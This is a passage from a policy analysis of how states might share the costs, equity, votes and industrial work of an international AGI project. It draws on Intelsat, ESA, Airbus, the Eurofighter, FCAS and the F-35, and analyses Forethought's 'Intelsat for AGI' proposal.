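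Congress must appropriate any money a president promises to other states, but the executive branch can grant access to chips and models by issuing export licences. The Commerce Department approved the Gulf chip sales of 2025 without a vote in Congress. A president can therefore promise access to chips and models more easily than cash, but the next president can also cancel it more easily.

The other founders in Forethought's proposal have lower formal barriers. All of them would still need their parliaments to vote for the money.

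| Country | What a major treaty needs |
|---|---|
| Britain | 21 sitting days before Parliament without an objection; the Commons can block it by objecting repeatedly |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | A government decision, normally after Parliament has had time to examine the text |
| Germany | A federal law |
| Netherlands | Approval by parliament, which can be tacit |
| Japan | Approval by the Diet, where the lower house has the final say |
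| South Korea | Consent of the National Assembly if the treaty affects security or imposes a heavy cost |

The European Union might also have to join, because it controls its members' trade policy. Its governments usually approve such agreements by a qualified majority, which is 15 of the 27 countries with 65% of the population, and the European Parliament often has to consent. If an agreement also covers matters that belong to the member states, each of them must ratify it under its own rules. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia, with about 3.6 million people, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. An AGI treaty would avoid some of these vetoes if it covered only trade and research and left out defence.

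### The appetite for transfers in late 2026

Recent decisions on foreign aid are discouraging. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $9 billion that it had already approved, most of it for foreign aid. Public pledges to climate funds for developing countries dropped by more than 70% in 2026, according to a Carbon Brief analysis republished in Resilience (*Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, 2026). In November the Solomon Islands, a small and fairly poor state, became the first country to pledge to the Green Climate Fund's next round (Green Climate Fund, 2026).

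Polls are a little more encouraging. The research organisation KFF has repeatedly found that Americans believe foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when it has been around 1%. Fewer say the country spends too much once they hear the real figure. But a large AGI transfer would take more than 1% of the budget, so this correction would do little to help a government defend one. Pollsters seem to have asked much more about regulating AI than about sharing its gains with other countries, so direct evidence is scarce.

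Congress has never voted on sharing the gains from AGI. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. They will also be well short of the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty, a number neither party has held since the 1960s. A larger aid budget looks possible under the new Congress, but a treaty that sent a fixed share of American AI profits abroad looks very unlikely before 2029.

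Legislators might be more willing to approve payments they saw as security spending. The head of the Green Climate Fund linked Britain's cut to a decision to spend more on security threats. An American president could present payments to Japan or the Netherlands as the price of a secure chip supply, and chip companies would have reason to lobby for the deal.

Putnam describes a similar bargain at the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised faster growth and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices. In each government a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and the package allowed that minority to win. A leader seeking votes for an AGI treaty would need a similar group at home, and its most important members would be the companies that would own the gains.

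## Equity shares and votes: Intelsat and an AGI project modelled on it

One president can promise aid and the next can cancel it, as happened with the Green Climate Fund. A share in a business is easier to defend at home than aid, because the country gets something back for its money. The best precedent is Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and a group of European countries founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Each member's percentage set what it paid, what it owned and how many votes it had.

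### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could have built the Intelsat network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the American government committed to sharing it before consulting any other country. The United States was losing the space race but was ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a network that reached developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. The telephone company AT&T planned its own system, which would mainly have linked rich countries.

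The United States also needed some cooperation from other countries, which had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them. The international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each country one vote. Gleason, an American official, later testified that Intelsat also spread the risk among telephone operators.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but their technology was too far behind. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

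### How Intelsat divided ownership, votes and returns

The negotiators based each member's quota on forecasts of its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American quota. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists quotas of 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, 3.75% for Canada, 2.75% for Australia, 2.2% for Italy, and 2% each for Japan and Switzerland. Ten smaller countries shared the other 5.7%.

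Votes matched quotas, so the United States could decide most matters alone. For 14 kinds of important decision, it needed 12.5 votes from other members. The Europeans had 30.5 of the remaining 39 votes, so they could block a decision if they stayed together. But if a dispute over the first satellites, their budget or their launch lasted more than 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them, so the Europeans could delay the network but not stop it.

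Members paid the first $200 million of costs according to their quotas. Users then paid charges that covered running costs, repaid the capital and gave the owners a return, which the economist Marcellus Snow puts at 14% a year. This return mattered less than it seems to, because members also paid it as users. Suppose charges total 100, of which 40 covers running costs and 60 goes to the owners. A member with 8% of the use and 8% of the equity pays 8 and gets back 4.8. Its net payment of 3.2 is 8% of the running costs, and would be the same however high the return was. Most of the benefit to members came as cheap service. Snow reports that the annual charge for a voice channel fell from $32,000 to less than $5,000.

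When new members joined, everyone's quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. In return for this control, the United States promised to renegotiate within a few years. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would get better terms later.

The permanent agreement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in 1973. It tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and limited any member to 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three of the board's governors, whatever share of the votes those supporters held. The United States could therefore lose a vote for the first time.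 Comsat, the private American company that had managed the network, kept that job for only six more years. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share of the investment fell to roughly a quarter in the 1980s.

The members quarrelled most over contracts. Under the 1964 agreement, the managers had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and could spread work in proportion to quotas only when bids were comparable. European firms could seldom match the American ones. Pelton (2025), in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, names Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace as suppliers of Intelsat's satellites from the late 1960s into the 1980s. By the early 1970s, the United States had provided 52% of the capital and received 92% of the spending. The permanent agreement replaced the quota rule with open international bidding, so equity gave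 members no claim to industrial work.

Intelsat also failed to remain the only network. From 1965 the American government refused to help allies build or launch competing communications satellites, which was one reason Europe developed its own rocket, Ariane. In *INTELSAT*, Levy (1975) traced how new uses of satellites created more political interests than a single agency could accommodate. The permanent agreement allowed members to set up separate systems after consulting the others, and several did. In 2001, after losing business to these systems and to undersea cables, Intelsat became a private company.

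### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought modelled its January 2026 proposal on Intelsat, and presents it as work in progress that is probably wrong in its details.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany together | 15% |
| All states in good standing, half of it in equal shares per country and half by population | 10% |
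| For sale in stages to other states, companies and individuals | 23% |

A state is in good standing if it does not train very large models without the project's permission and does not attack members. The English-speaking founders already share secret intelligence with one another, and the other four matter to the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes the United States would refuse to include it, and leaves Taiwan out because its presence might keep China from joining later. Both could still buy in as ordinary members, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

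Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the AGI, what values it has, when to release it and whether to publish its weights.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Forethought, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% | At most 40% | 52% |
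| Votes the United States needs from others on major decisions | 12.5, or 8.5 on some after 60 days | At least 26.7 | 14.7, and the agreement of five other founders |
| Can the others overrule the United States? | No | Yes, if all but three governors agree | No |

The two-thirds voting rule may not restrain the United States much, because companies and individuals who buy shares get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would carry 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds. The founders' rule would then be the only check, and Forethought's draft treaty omits it. If China bought the 23% instead, it would have more votes than the eight smaller founders together, and without the founders' rule, China and the United States could pass major decisions by themselves. The smaller founders should therefore care more about that rule than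 about another percentage point of equity.

### Is 52% enough for the leader?

Suppose that every shareholder pays a share of the costs equal to its equity. If the project's net worth is V and the leader could make L alone, the leader gains by joining only if

0.52V ≥ L, or V ≥ 1.92L.

The project must therefore be worth almost twice what the leader could achieve alone. In the three-state example, the leader would get 52, which is 8 less than it could make alone, so the project would have to be worth at least 115.

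The answer changes if some shareholders pay more or less than their share of the costs.

| Who pays | Leader's share of the net worth | Project's minimum worth, as a multiple of the leader's solo worth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays in proportion to equity | 52% | 1.92 |
| Buyers of the 23% pay its full expected value, so the other shareholders keep the whole gain | 67.5% | 1.48 |
| States in good standing pay nothing for their 10%, and costs are half of revenue | 46.2% | 2.16 |

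Selling the 23% at its full value would make the proposal much easier for the United States to accept. The leader in the example would get 67.5, which is inside its core range of 65 to 75. But 13 would go to states outside the project, leaving the other founders 19.5 between them, less than the 25 that the chip state and the partner could make together. The three states in the example have no gains to spare for outsiders. The founders would have to gain at least as much from a reserve like this as they give away. Forethought offers it to persuade other states not to race, steal the model's weights or cut corners on safety, and the gains would have to come from that.

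Pooling chips alone would not make the project valuable enough. Even the easiest condition in the table requires a 48% gain, and allies' chips would add only about a quarter to the American stock. The rest would have to come from faster chip supply, shared costs, a monopoly on AGI or a lower risk of disaster.

Otherwise the leader's solo worth would have to be lower than it looks. In the earlier example, a chip cut-off reduced it to 44, so a share of 52 would be enough. But the same threat raised the chip state's Shapley share to 27.2, while Forethought gives all eight smaller founders 15% between them. The chip states should ask for much more if they can credibly cut off supply, and if they can't, the United States has little reason to settle for 52%.

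### What the smaller founders get

The eight smaller founders would get an average of just under 1.9% each. Their combined 15% is slightly less than their share of the world economy, while the United States would get about twice its share of the world economy. A country that hosts an irreplaceable stage of chip production would get about as much as one that hosts none, unless the founders divided the 15% unequally.

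The smaller founders would get more than equity. Half of the project's computing power would be in their countries, an average of just over 6% each. Members could also buy advanced chips and take part in decisions, and their chip companies would get large orders. Forethought thinks these countries would join mainly because the alternative is an AGI that the United States controls alone, which might leave them powerless. This is the rivalry version of the example, in which a state accepts a small share to avoid something worse.

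Paying for the equity could also be difficult. If a training run cost $1 trillion, a 1.9% share would cost about $19 billion, or roughly 7% of New Zealand's annual output. Intelsat let members decline to pay beyond the first $200 million, and reduced their quotas if others paid instead. Under that rule, the smaller founders of an AGI project could lose most of their stake. Suppose they hold 15 of 100 shares and the project sells another 900 at the original price to pay for larger training runs. If they buy none, their stake drops to 1.5%. If the shares had become ten times as valuable and sold at that price, the project would need to sell only 90 more, and the smaller founders would keep 7.9%. They should insist that later shares sell at their current value. Forethought would also let members contribute goods and services, so the Netherlands might pay partly in lithography machines.

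### Votes without control of the data centres

The other founders' votes would be worth little if the United States could ignore the result. It might be able to, because half of the data centres would be on American soil and the company running the project would probably be American. As a safeguard, Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all the founding states access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part of them, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

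If any founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand could shut down the project. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a better arrangement. Several countries would each send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. To stop the project, a large enough group of countries would have to withhold their messages.

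Neither safeguard is certain to work. A model has to be decrypted to run, so the state with the machines might be able to copy it. That state might also find a way to disable the switches. The smaller founders would do better to rely on their own half of the computing power, which the United States could not seize without attacking or coercing its allies. That half would protect them less if the United States had a copy of AGI that could quickly make up for the lost computing power.

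Forethought's timetable for renegotiation could also hurt the smaller founders. Its proposed treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Renegotiation helped the Europeans in Intelsat because the American lead was shrinking. Renegotiation after AGI is likely to come when the leader needs the others least, so the smaller founders would want guarantees of both voting rules and a minimum share.

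### States outside, and more generous divisions

The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 0.9% from the reserve, half as much as an average small founder. Forethought calls the project's membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country. The reserve's recipients would pay nothing for their shares, and if the project made $10 trillion a year, the reserve would receive $1 trillion, several times what rich countries now give in aid.

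However, outsiders could not count on that income. Whether a state is in good standing is a major decision, so the members could vote to cut off its share, and the state itself would have little or no say. A government that had already given up its own frontier models would then lose the income too.

Bostrom discusses two kinds of project that would give laggards more. One resembles CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote regardless of what it pays. Among Forethought's founders, that would give the United States one vote in nine. The other is a project run by the United Nations. If the UN project divided all of its equity by the formula that Forethought uses for the reserve, the United States would get about 2.4%, and would gain by joining only if the project were worth at least 42 times what the country could make alone. Bostrom thinks a UN project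 might have little chance of winning over those who now hold power and money, and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from almost 200 countries.

### Letting investors decide the division

Bostrom's own model, in which companies build AGI and sell shares worldwide, has no negotiated split. Individuals, funds and governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The companies could issue shares with different voting power, and sell those with more votes only to citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. The companies could also put some data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

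The division would therefore depend on who had money to invest. Bostrom compares worldwide share ownership with a project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 for the American project and is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is still extremely unequal.

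Buying shares is also a poor substitute for a side payment. An investor who pays a fair price gains nothing on average, so a chip state would get no reward for its cooperation unless the market had undervalued AGI. Taxes would favour the host as well. If foreigners owned 48% of an American company and the United States taxed its profits at 21%, Americans and their government would keep about 62% of those profits. Bostrom acknowledges that other countries might prefer an Intelsat-style project for this reason.

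But the model requires much less of the leader. It needs no treaty or public money, and it could start immediately because many AI companies already sell shares. Foreigners who owned part of an American company would also have less reason to sabotage it, although Bostrom does not expect this to persuade America's rivals to give up their own AI programmes. The model could also exist alongside a treaty. For example, a chip state could negotiate a fixed payment for its cooperation and spend some of the money on shares.

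### Would the United States join?

Forethought expects the United States to gain foreign researchers from the project, as well as shared costs and earlier access to chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets, sell to China or start their own project. Forethought argues that these threats need not be very credible, because the United States would still control most decisions. But that control does not make up for a 48% reduction in its share of the gains, unless sharing the project raises its total value enough or the other shareholders pay a high price for their equity.

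Intelsat is weak evidence that the United States would agree to such a project. The US government wanted foreign participation in Intelsat for its own reasons, and satellites were useless without ground stations at both ends of a call. American companies can sell access to AI in other countries without those countries' governments owning any of it. On the other hand, the United States now depends on foreign suppliers for its chips, whereas it did not depend on them for its satellites.

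Whether American leaders would accept also depends on what they expect from AGI. Forethought thinks they are more likely to compare it to electricity or the internet than to expect AI to improve itself very rapidly. If they expected a technology like electricity, sharing the cost would be one of the main attractions. If they expected rapid self-improvement, other countries would make more serious threats and the United States would pay more to secure its chips. Forethought thinks an international project is more likely in that case, but American leaders would be most reluctant to give allies a switch that could turn AGI off.

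## Payment in industrial work: ESA, Airbus and the F-35

Owning equity in Intelsat did not entitle members to any of the work of building its satellites, and European governments resented how much of that work went to American firms. In their own joint projects, they have usually insisted on a workshare, or part of the industrial work, for each member's firms.

Workshare has some advantages over cash. Voters can see it when a minister opens a factory, and the local union will then lobby to keep the project going. It is also hard to take back, because the machines and trained staff stay in the country and the project has to find another supplier before it can drop the existing one.

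Paying a partner in contracts is expensive, though. Suppose the leader's own firm would do a job for 20, and the country that does the job gains 5 in profits, taxes and skills. If the partner's firm gets the job but charges 22, the partner gains 5 and the leader loses 7, which is the 5 in gains plus the extra 2 in price. Giving the partner the same benefit in cash would have cost the leader only 5. Governments often prefer the contract anyway, because the paying legislature sees a purchase instead of foreign aid.

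### ESA: contracts in proportion to payments

The European Space Agency, which has 23 member states, uses the strictest version of workshare. Under its rule of geographical return, or juste retour, a member's firms should receive contracts in proportion to what the member pays. The formula comes from the agency's founding convention, the relevant part of which appears in JAXA's *Annex V*:

return coefficient = share of the value of all contracts ÷ share of all contributions.

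The ideal coefficient is 1 for every country. ESA weights the value of each contract by its technological interest before calculating the coefficient, so that it cannot give a country its share in routine work alone.

Suppose a country pays 10% of the contributions and ESA places contracts worth €800 million. The country's firms win €76 million, or 9.5%, so its coefficient is 0.95. But if half of their work is routine and counts at half its value, while everyone else's counts in full, their weighted total is €57 million out of €781 million, or 7.3%, and the coefficient drops to 0.73.

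The convention requires the lower limit to be at least 0.8. If a member is below the limit at a three-yearly review, the director general has to propose a remedy that works within a year and respects the normal procurement rules. If the imbalance persists, fixing it takes precedence over those rules. In the example, ESA could reach 0.8 by moving about €5.5 million of fully counted work from other countries' firms to the member's firms. Reaching 0.98, which ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives as an example of a more recent target, would take about €19.5 million.

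Britain's coefficient was 0.99 at the end of 2024, according to a UK government analysis. This does not mean that 99 cents of every euro came back, because the coefficient compares shares and ESA also has to pay its own staff.

About 20% of members' contributions to ESA go to mandatory activities, mainly science, which they fund according to GDP. The other 80% goes to optional programmes such as rockets, telecommunications and Earth observation, and each government chooses which to support and by how much. ESA calculates the return for each programme separately, and a country's surplus in one cannot make up for a shortage in another. The agency also audits companies to decide which country they belong to, based on where they do the work and make decisions as well as where they are registered.

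Governments seem willing to pay on these terms. At a meeting in Bremen in November 2025, ministers committed a record €22.3 billion, which ESA (2025) puts at 17% more than in 2022 after inflation. The director general, Josef Aschbacher, had proposed €22.25 billion, and he said ministers had never come so close to a proposal (SpacePolicyOnline, *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding*, 2025). Germany alone provided 23% (Aschbacher, *Results of the ESA Ministerial Council Meeting 2025*). But worries about Russia and American reliability had also made space more important to European governments. And Britain cut its contribution even though its firms were getting almost exactly the contracts they were due. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* lists that cut as one of the two largest it identifies.

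Critics usually complain that the geo-return rule makes main contractors choose subcontractors by nationality. Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* reports that people often blame this for delays. A European Commission report quoted in *ESA is reviewing its geo-return policy* calls the rule a source of economic inefficiency that makes European firms less competitive. The rule's defenders reply that governments would contribute less money without it. Reliable estimates of the rule's cost are scarce because nobody can observe what a satellite built under it would have cost under open competition.

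ESA has been trying out a reform. European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge* describes a "Fair Contribution" scheme for a competition among new rocket companies. Firms would choose their partners freely, and governments would then adjust their contributions to match where the work had gone. If two countries each planned to pay 50 and one country's firms won work worth 70, that country would pay 70 and the other 30. Work would go to the best bidder, but the winner's finance ministry would have to find 20 that it had not budgeted for. *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, from the industry's trade association, Eurospace, warns that any reform has to protect opportunities for members whose space industries are still emerging.

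The rocket competition was closer to national funding. ESA shortlisted five companies, then asked each company's host country whether it would contribute, according to European Spaceflight's *Updated*. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists the pledges.

| Country | Pledge (€ million) | Amount for its own firms (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 363.5 | 357.4 |
| France | 179 | 179 |
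| Spain | 169 | 169 |
| Britain | 144 | 21.7, with 112.3 not yet assigned |

Germany, France and Spain thus directed 99% of their money to their own firms. The British company, Orbex, then closed, and most of Britain's money still had no recipient when ESA signed the first three contracts, worth €544 million (European Spaceflight, *ESA Awards €544 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts*). A little money crossed borders, since the €186.9 million contract for Rocket Factory Augsburg, a German firm that plans to launch from Scotland, includes a British contribution (ESA, *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge*).

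### Airbus and the Eurofighter: work in proportion to ownership and orders

Airbus began as a partnership of national aircraft makers. After British Aerospace joined in 1979, the French and German partners each owned 37.9%, the British 20% and the Spanish 4.2%. Britain made the wings, Germany much of the fuselage, France the cockpit and Spain the horizontal tail.

Airbus's owners were also its suppliers, so they had a reason to overcharge it. If British Aerospace added 10 to the price of a set of wings, it lost 2 as a 20% owner and kept the other 8. The partners turned Airbus into a single company in 2001, which removed most of this incentive. The British sold their stake in 2006, and Britain has since left the European Union, but it still makes the wings.

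The split also caused technical problems. In 2006 wiring from Hamburg did not fit the A380 airliner in Toulouse, partly because the sites used different versions of the same design software. Airbus's parent company expected the resulting delays to reduce its profits by €4.8 billion by 2010.

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed the Eurofighter combat aircraft together and agreed to divide the work in proportion to the number of aircraft each planned to buy. France had left the talks in 1985 because it wanted to lead the design and needed a lighter aircraft that could fly from a carrier. When the Cold War ended, the four partners all cut their orders, and Germany cut the most.

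| | Original plan | Work | After the cuts | Work implied | Deal of 1996 | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 | 33% | 232 | 40% | 232 | 37% |
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 140 | 24% | 180 | 29% |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 121 | 21% | 121 | 20% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 15% | 87 | 14% |

Germany refused to let its share of the work drop from 33% to 24%. As a compromise, it ordered another 40 fighters, more than it had wanted, to keep five percentage points of the work.

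A rule like this rewards governments for promising large orders early and cutting them once the factories exist. Britain eventually took 160 aircraft instead of 232. Each country also ran its own final assembly line, and for a long time Italy made the left wings while Spain made the right ones. Britain's National Audit Office found in 2011 that each aircraft was costing the country 75% more than planned. Workshare accounts for only part of the increase, since the development costs were also spread over fewer aircraft.

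The A400M, a military transport aircraft, had similar problems. European governments pressed Airbus to use a new engine from a European consortium instead of a cheaper Canadian one. Problems with the engine's control software then helped delay the aircraft by years, and in 2010 the buyers agreed to provide another €3.5 billion. In 2020 a report by the French Sénat proposed avoiding the A400M's errors on the next European fighter by putting the firm with proven skills in charge of each part, a principle called "best athlete".

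### The fighter that France and Germany could not divide

That fighter was part of the Future Combat Air System, or FCAS, which France, Germany and Spain set up between 2017 and 2019. The system would have combined a new aircraft with drones and a shared data network. Its cost was recently estimated at €80 billion to €100 billion, according to Euronews (2026). Dassault, which makes France's Rafale fighter, represented French industry, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain.

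The two companies never agreed on how to divide the work. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) describes years of delays over work packages, and RUSI's *FCAS* reports that in 2025 neither firm submitted the bid required for the next phase. By then Dassault wanted 80% of the work on the fighter, up from a third, according to AASSDN, a French association of former intelligence officers. If the three countries had paid equal shares, an 80% share would have given France a return coefficient of 2.4 on the fighter, and Germany and Spain an average of 0.3. Work on the drones and the network might have made up some of the difference.

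Dassault had a serious argument for leading work on the fighter. Its representative told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that an alliance must not weaken the competent partner for the sake of the others, and that those with the skills should lead. A separate report to the Assemblée nationale agreed that the project could go ahead only if Dassault were clearly recognised as leader of the fighter. Dassault also rejected what its chief executive, Éric Trappier, saw as a Eurofighter-style division of work (remarks reported in Barone (2026), *SCAF's question mark*).

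According to CSDS (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, Dassault suspected that Germany wanted the project's technology to build fighters without France later, while Airbus and Germany suspected that Dassault wanted German money without giving up any control or know-how. Jobs were a smaller part of the quarrel than this Franco-German split suggests, because Airbus also employs people in France. One of its managers told the Assemblée nationale that the company has 50,000 staff there and buys €17 billion of French goods and services every year.

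Dassault was like the leader in the earlier two-round example, which compensates its partner with a copy of its model and then faces a partner with a better outside option. Even a large share of the work could not settle the dispute, because Germany wanted to learn from the work and Dassault refused to share its knowledge. The countries also needed different aircraft. DW reports Merz's view that France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and Germany did not.

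On 8 June 2026 Merz and Macron abandoned the joint fighter after concluding that the companies would never agree. Space War's *Spain says end of joint fighter jet project 'worrying for Europe'* quotes the Spanish defence minister's complaint that industry's interests had come before Europe's security.

Neither side had a good outside option. Trappier told French senators in July that Dassault had the skills to build a new fighter but could not pay for it alone. Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* reports that he was open to a non-European partner, under French leadership, and offered an improved Rafale as a fallback. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, says that German industry cannot build a fighter alone either, and plans to choose between two alternatives by the end of March 2027 (dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026)).

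Germany could join Britain, Italy and Japan in the Global Combat Air Programme, whose aircraft is due in 2035. Britain's prime minister invited Germany in October, and Euronews' *Airbus will Kampfflugzeug-Deal mit Großbritannien, Japan und Italien nach Rivalen-Aus* (2026) reports that Airbus wants a deal. Germany's other option is a new European aircraft for the early 2040s. Linnemann's *Schweden oder Briten* (2026) reports that a German defence ministry paper recommends building it with Sweden and Spain.

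Germany's late arrival is a workshare problem for the countries already in the British programme. Each holds a third of the company designing the aircraft. A fourth equal member would reduce each share to a quarter, so each country's firms would lose a quarter of their development work. Each government would also pay a quarter less, but the firms that lobby it would not benefit. In November the *Financial Times* reported that Italy's defence minister wanted to limit Germany to observer status, and that Rome and Tokyo feared delay and a smaller share of the work. Linnemann (2026) notes in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* that Italy quickly denied this and called observer status a first step towards full membership, but he doubts the denial.

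### The F-35: competition instead of guaranteed shares

The United States chose a different rule when it invited eight allies to help develop the F-35. The allies paid to join at one of three levels, and a higher level brought more influence over the aircraft's requirements, but none was guaranteed a share of the work. The main contractor Lockheed Martin and its suppliers were supposed to choose the bids that offered the best value, and the partners agreed not to demand work in return for buying the aircraft.

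| Level | Partners | Paid towards development | Work for their firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | About $2 billion | Rear fuselage, ejection seats and the system for vertical landing |
| 2 | Italy | About $1 billion | An assembly line and some of the wings |
| 2 | Netherlands | $800 million | Structural parts, wiring and engine maintenance |
| 3 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey | Roughly $110 million to $175 million each | Parts and, for some, maintenance |

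Britain did best of the partner countries in the F-35 programme. The British government says that British firms make about 15% of each aircraft by value, though Britain planned to buy only 138 of the roughly 3,200 that all nine countries expected to order, or about 4%. Its firms, such as Rolls-Royce, had skills that Lockheed Martin needed. Countries with weaker industries did less well and complained early, so Lockheed Martin reserved some contracts for bidders from partner countries to keep them content. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, pointed out in 2003 that this departed from the competitive approach the United States had set.

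The F-35 rule also let a country's firms win work whether or not the country had ordered aircraft. Canada kept paying its dues, and its firms kept winning contracts, while its politicians argued for more than a decade about whether to buy the aircraft. It ordered 88 in 2023. Under the Eurofighter rule, Canada would have had to choose much sooner between ordering and losing the work.

Turkey's share of the F-35 work did not protect it when it fell out with the United States, the programme's leader. In July 2019 the United States expelled it for buying a Russian air defence system, which American officials feared could help Russia learn to detect the aircraft. Turkish firms made about 1,000 of the aircraft's parts. The Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million on replacing them and to stop buying from Turkey within a year, but it kept some Turkish suppliers for longer because it did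 not yet have enough parts from elsewhere. Turkey lost future work that the Pentagon had valued at more than $9 billion, as well as the 100 aircraft it planned to buy. Its workshare made the expulsion slower and more expensive for the United States, but Turkey lost far more.

### What each rule costs, and whether members stay

| | ESA | Eurofighter | F-35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule keeps steady | Contracts relative to payments | Work relative to planned orders | Choice by price and quality |
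| Who does best | Members whose firms would lose open competitions | Members that promise large orders and later cut them | Members with the strongest firms |
| Main cost | Suppliers picked by nationality | Duplicate factories and surplus orders | Disappointed partners |
| Who left | Nobody | France, before the four agreed their shares | Turkey, by expulsion |

ESA has the best record of the three, but it is also the easiest to stay in. Its members choose most of what they pay for, so a country that loses interest in rockets can stop funding them without leaving the agency. Countries in the fighter programmes did not have that choice.

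Economists who study defence projects often use a rule of thumb, described by Keith Hartley, that total development costs rise with the square root of the number of partners. Four equal partners would together spend twice as much as one country alone, so each would pay half of what it would have paid alone. The evidence for this rule is thin and concerns aircraft projects in which governments divided most of the work. If the rule held for AGI, and nine founders split the cost as Forethought proposes to split the project's equity, the United States would pay 52% of three times the cost, or 156% of what it would have spent alone. At that share, it would pay more than it would alone in any group larger than three, and would need some other gain to make up the difference.

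The three-state example leaves even less room for waste. The leader and the chip state can make 90 without the partner, and the partner can make 10 alone, so a project worth 100 creates no surplus. If giving work to the partner's firms wasted 2, the project would be worth 98 and the core would be empty. In the rivalry version, where a partner left outside gets only 2, the project could waste up to 5. If it wasted more, it would be worth less than 95, half the total worth of the three pairs, and the core would also be empty. Inefficient work is therefore a poor way to pay a laggard that adds little, unless the laggard fears being left out.

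### What an AGI project could share out

Data centres are the obvious candidate for work to give the eight smaller founders. They are large and visible, and Forethought already proposes putting half of the project's computing power in those countries. But most of the money goes on chips. If chips and other imported equipment make up two thirds of a site's cost, only the remaining third is local work. Half of the data centres would then give the eight countries about 17% of the project's spending, slightly more than the 15% they would pay for. Under ESA's formula, that is a return coefficient of 1.1. If the project counted construction and power supply at half their value, as ESA might, the coefficient would drop to 0.7.

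A host country would still gain things the coefficient leaves out. The machines would be on its soil, and a site with a grid connection takes years to replace.

Chip-industry contracts are a weaker form of payment, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea already sell their products to whoever is building AI. Counting those sales as workshare would give them nothing new. The project would have to offer more than the market does, such as ten years of guaranteed orders or funding for factories that a company would not risk building alone.

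Evaluation, or testing models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, may be the easiest work to divide. Although running four assembly lines is wasteful, four teams that test the same model separately may catch problems that one would miss. Evaluation also costs little compared with training, and it gives smaller members knowledge they need to use their votes. Britain has a head start because its AI Security Institute already tests leading models. Testers would need deep access to the model, but they could run most tests without holding a copy.

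Research posts also cost little, and a project could allot them by nationality, but they raise the same difficulty that ended the Franco-German fighter. Researchers who spend three years in the leading laboratory go home knowing how to build what it builds, so their governments would want the posts and the leader might refuse. The French Sénat's 2020 proposals for the fighter included a compromise in which companies would keep the technology they brought with them, while every country would have enough rights over what the project invented to maintain and improve the aircraft later. That is hard to apply to AI, because a new training method usually builds on older ones that a company has kept secret.

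A single large training run is hard to split between sites. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to keep them close together. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, so distance alone does not rule out splitting a run. But when every site works in step, the slowest holds up the rest, and any host government could halt the run by switching off its own part. The smaller founders might want this power, and a leading state in a hurry would probably pay a good deal to avoid giving it to them.

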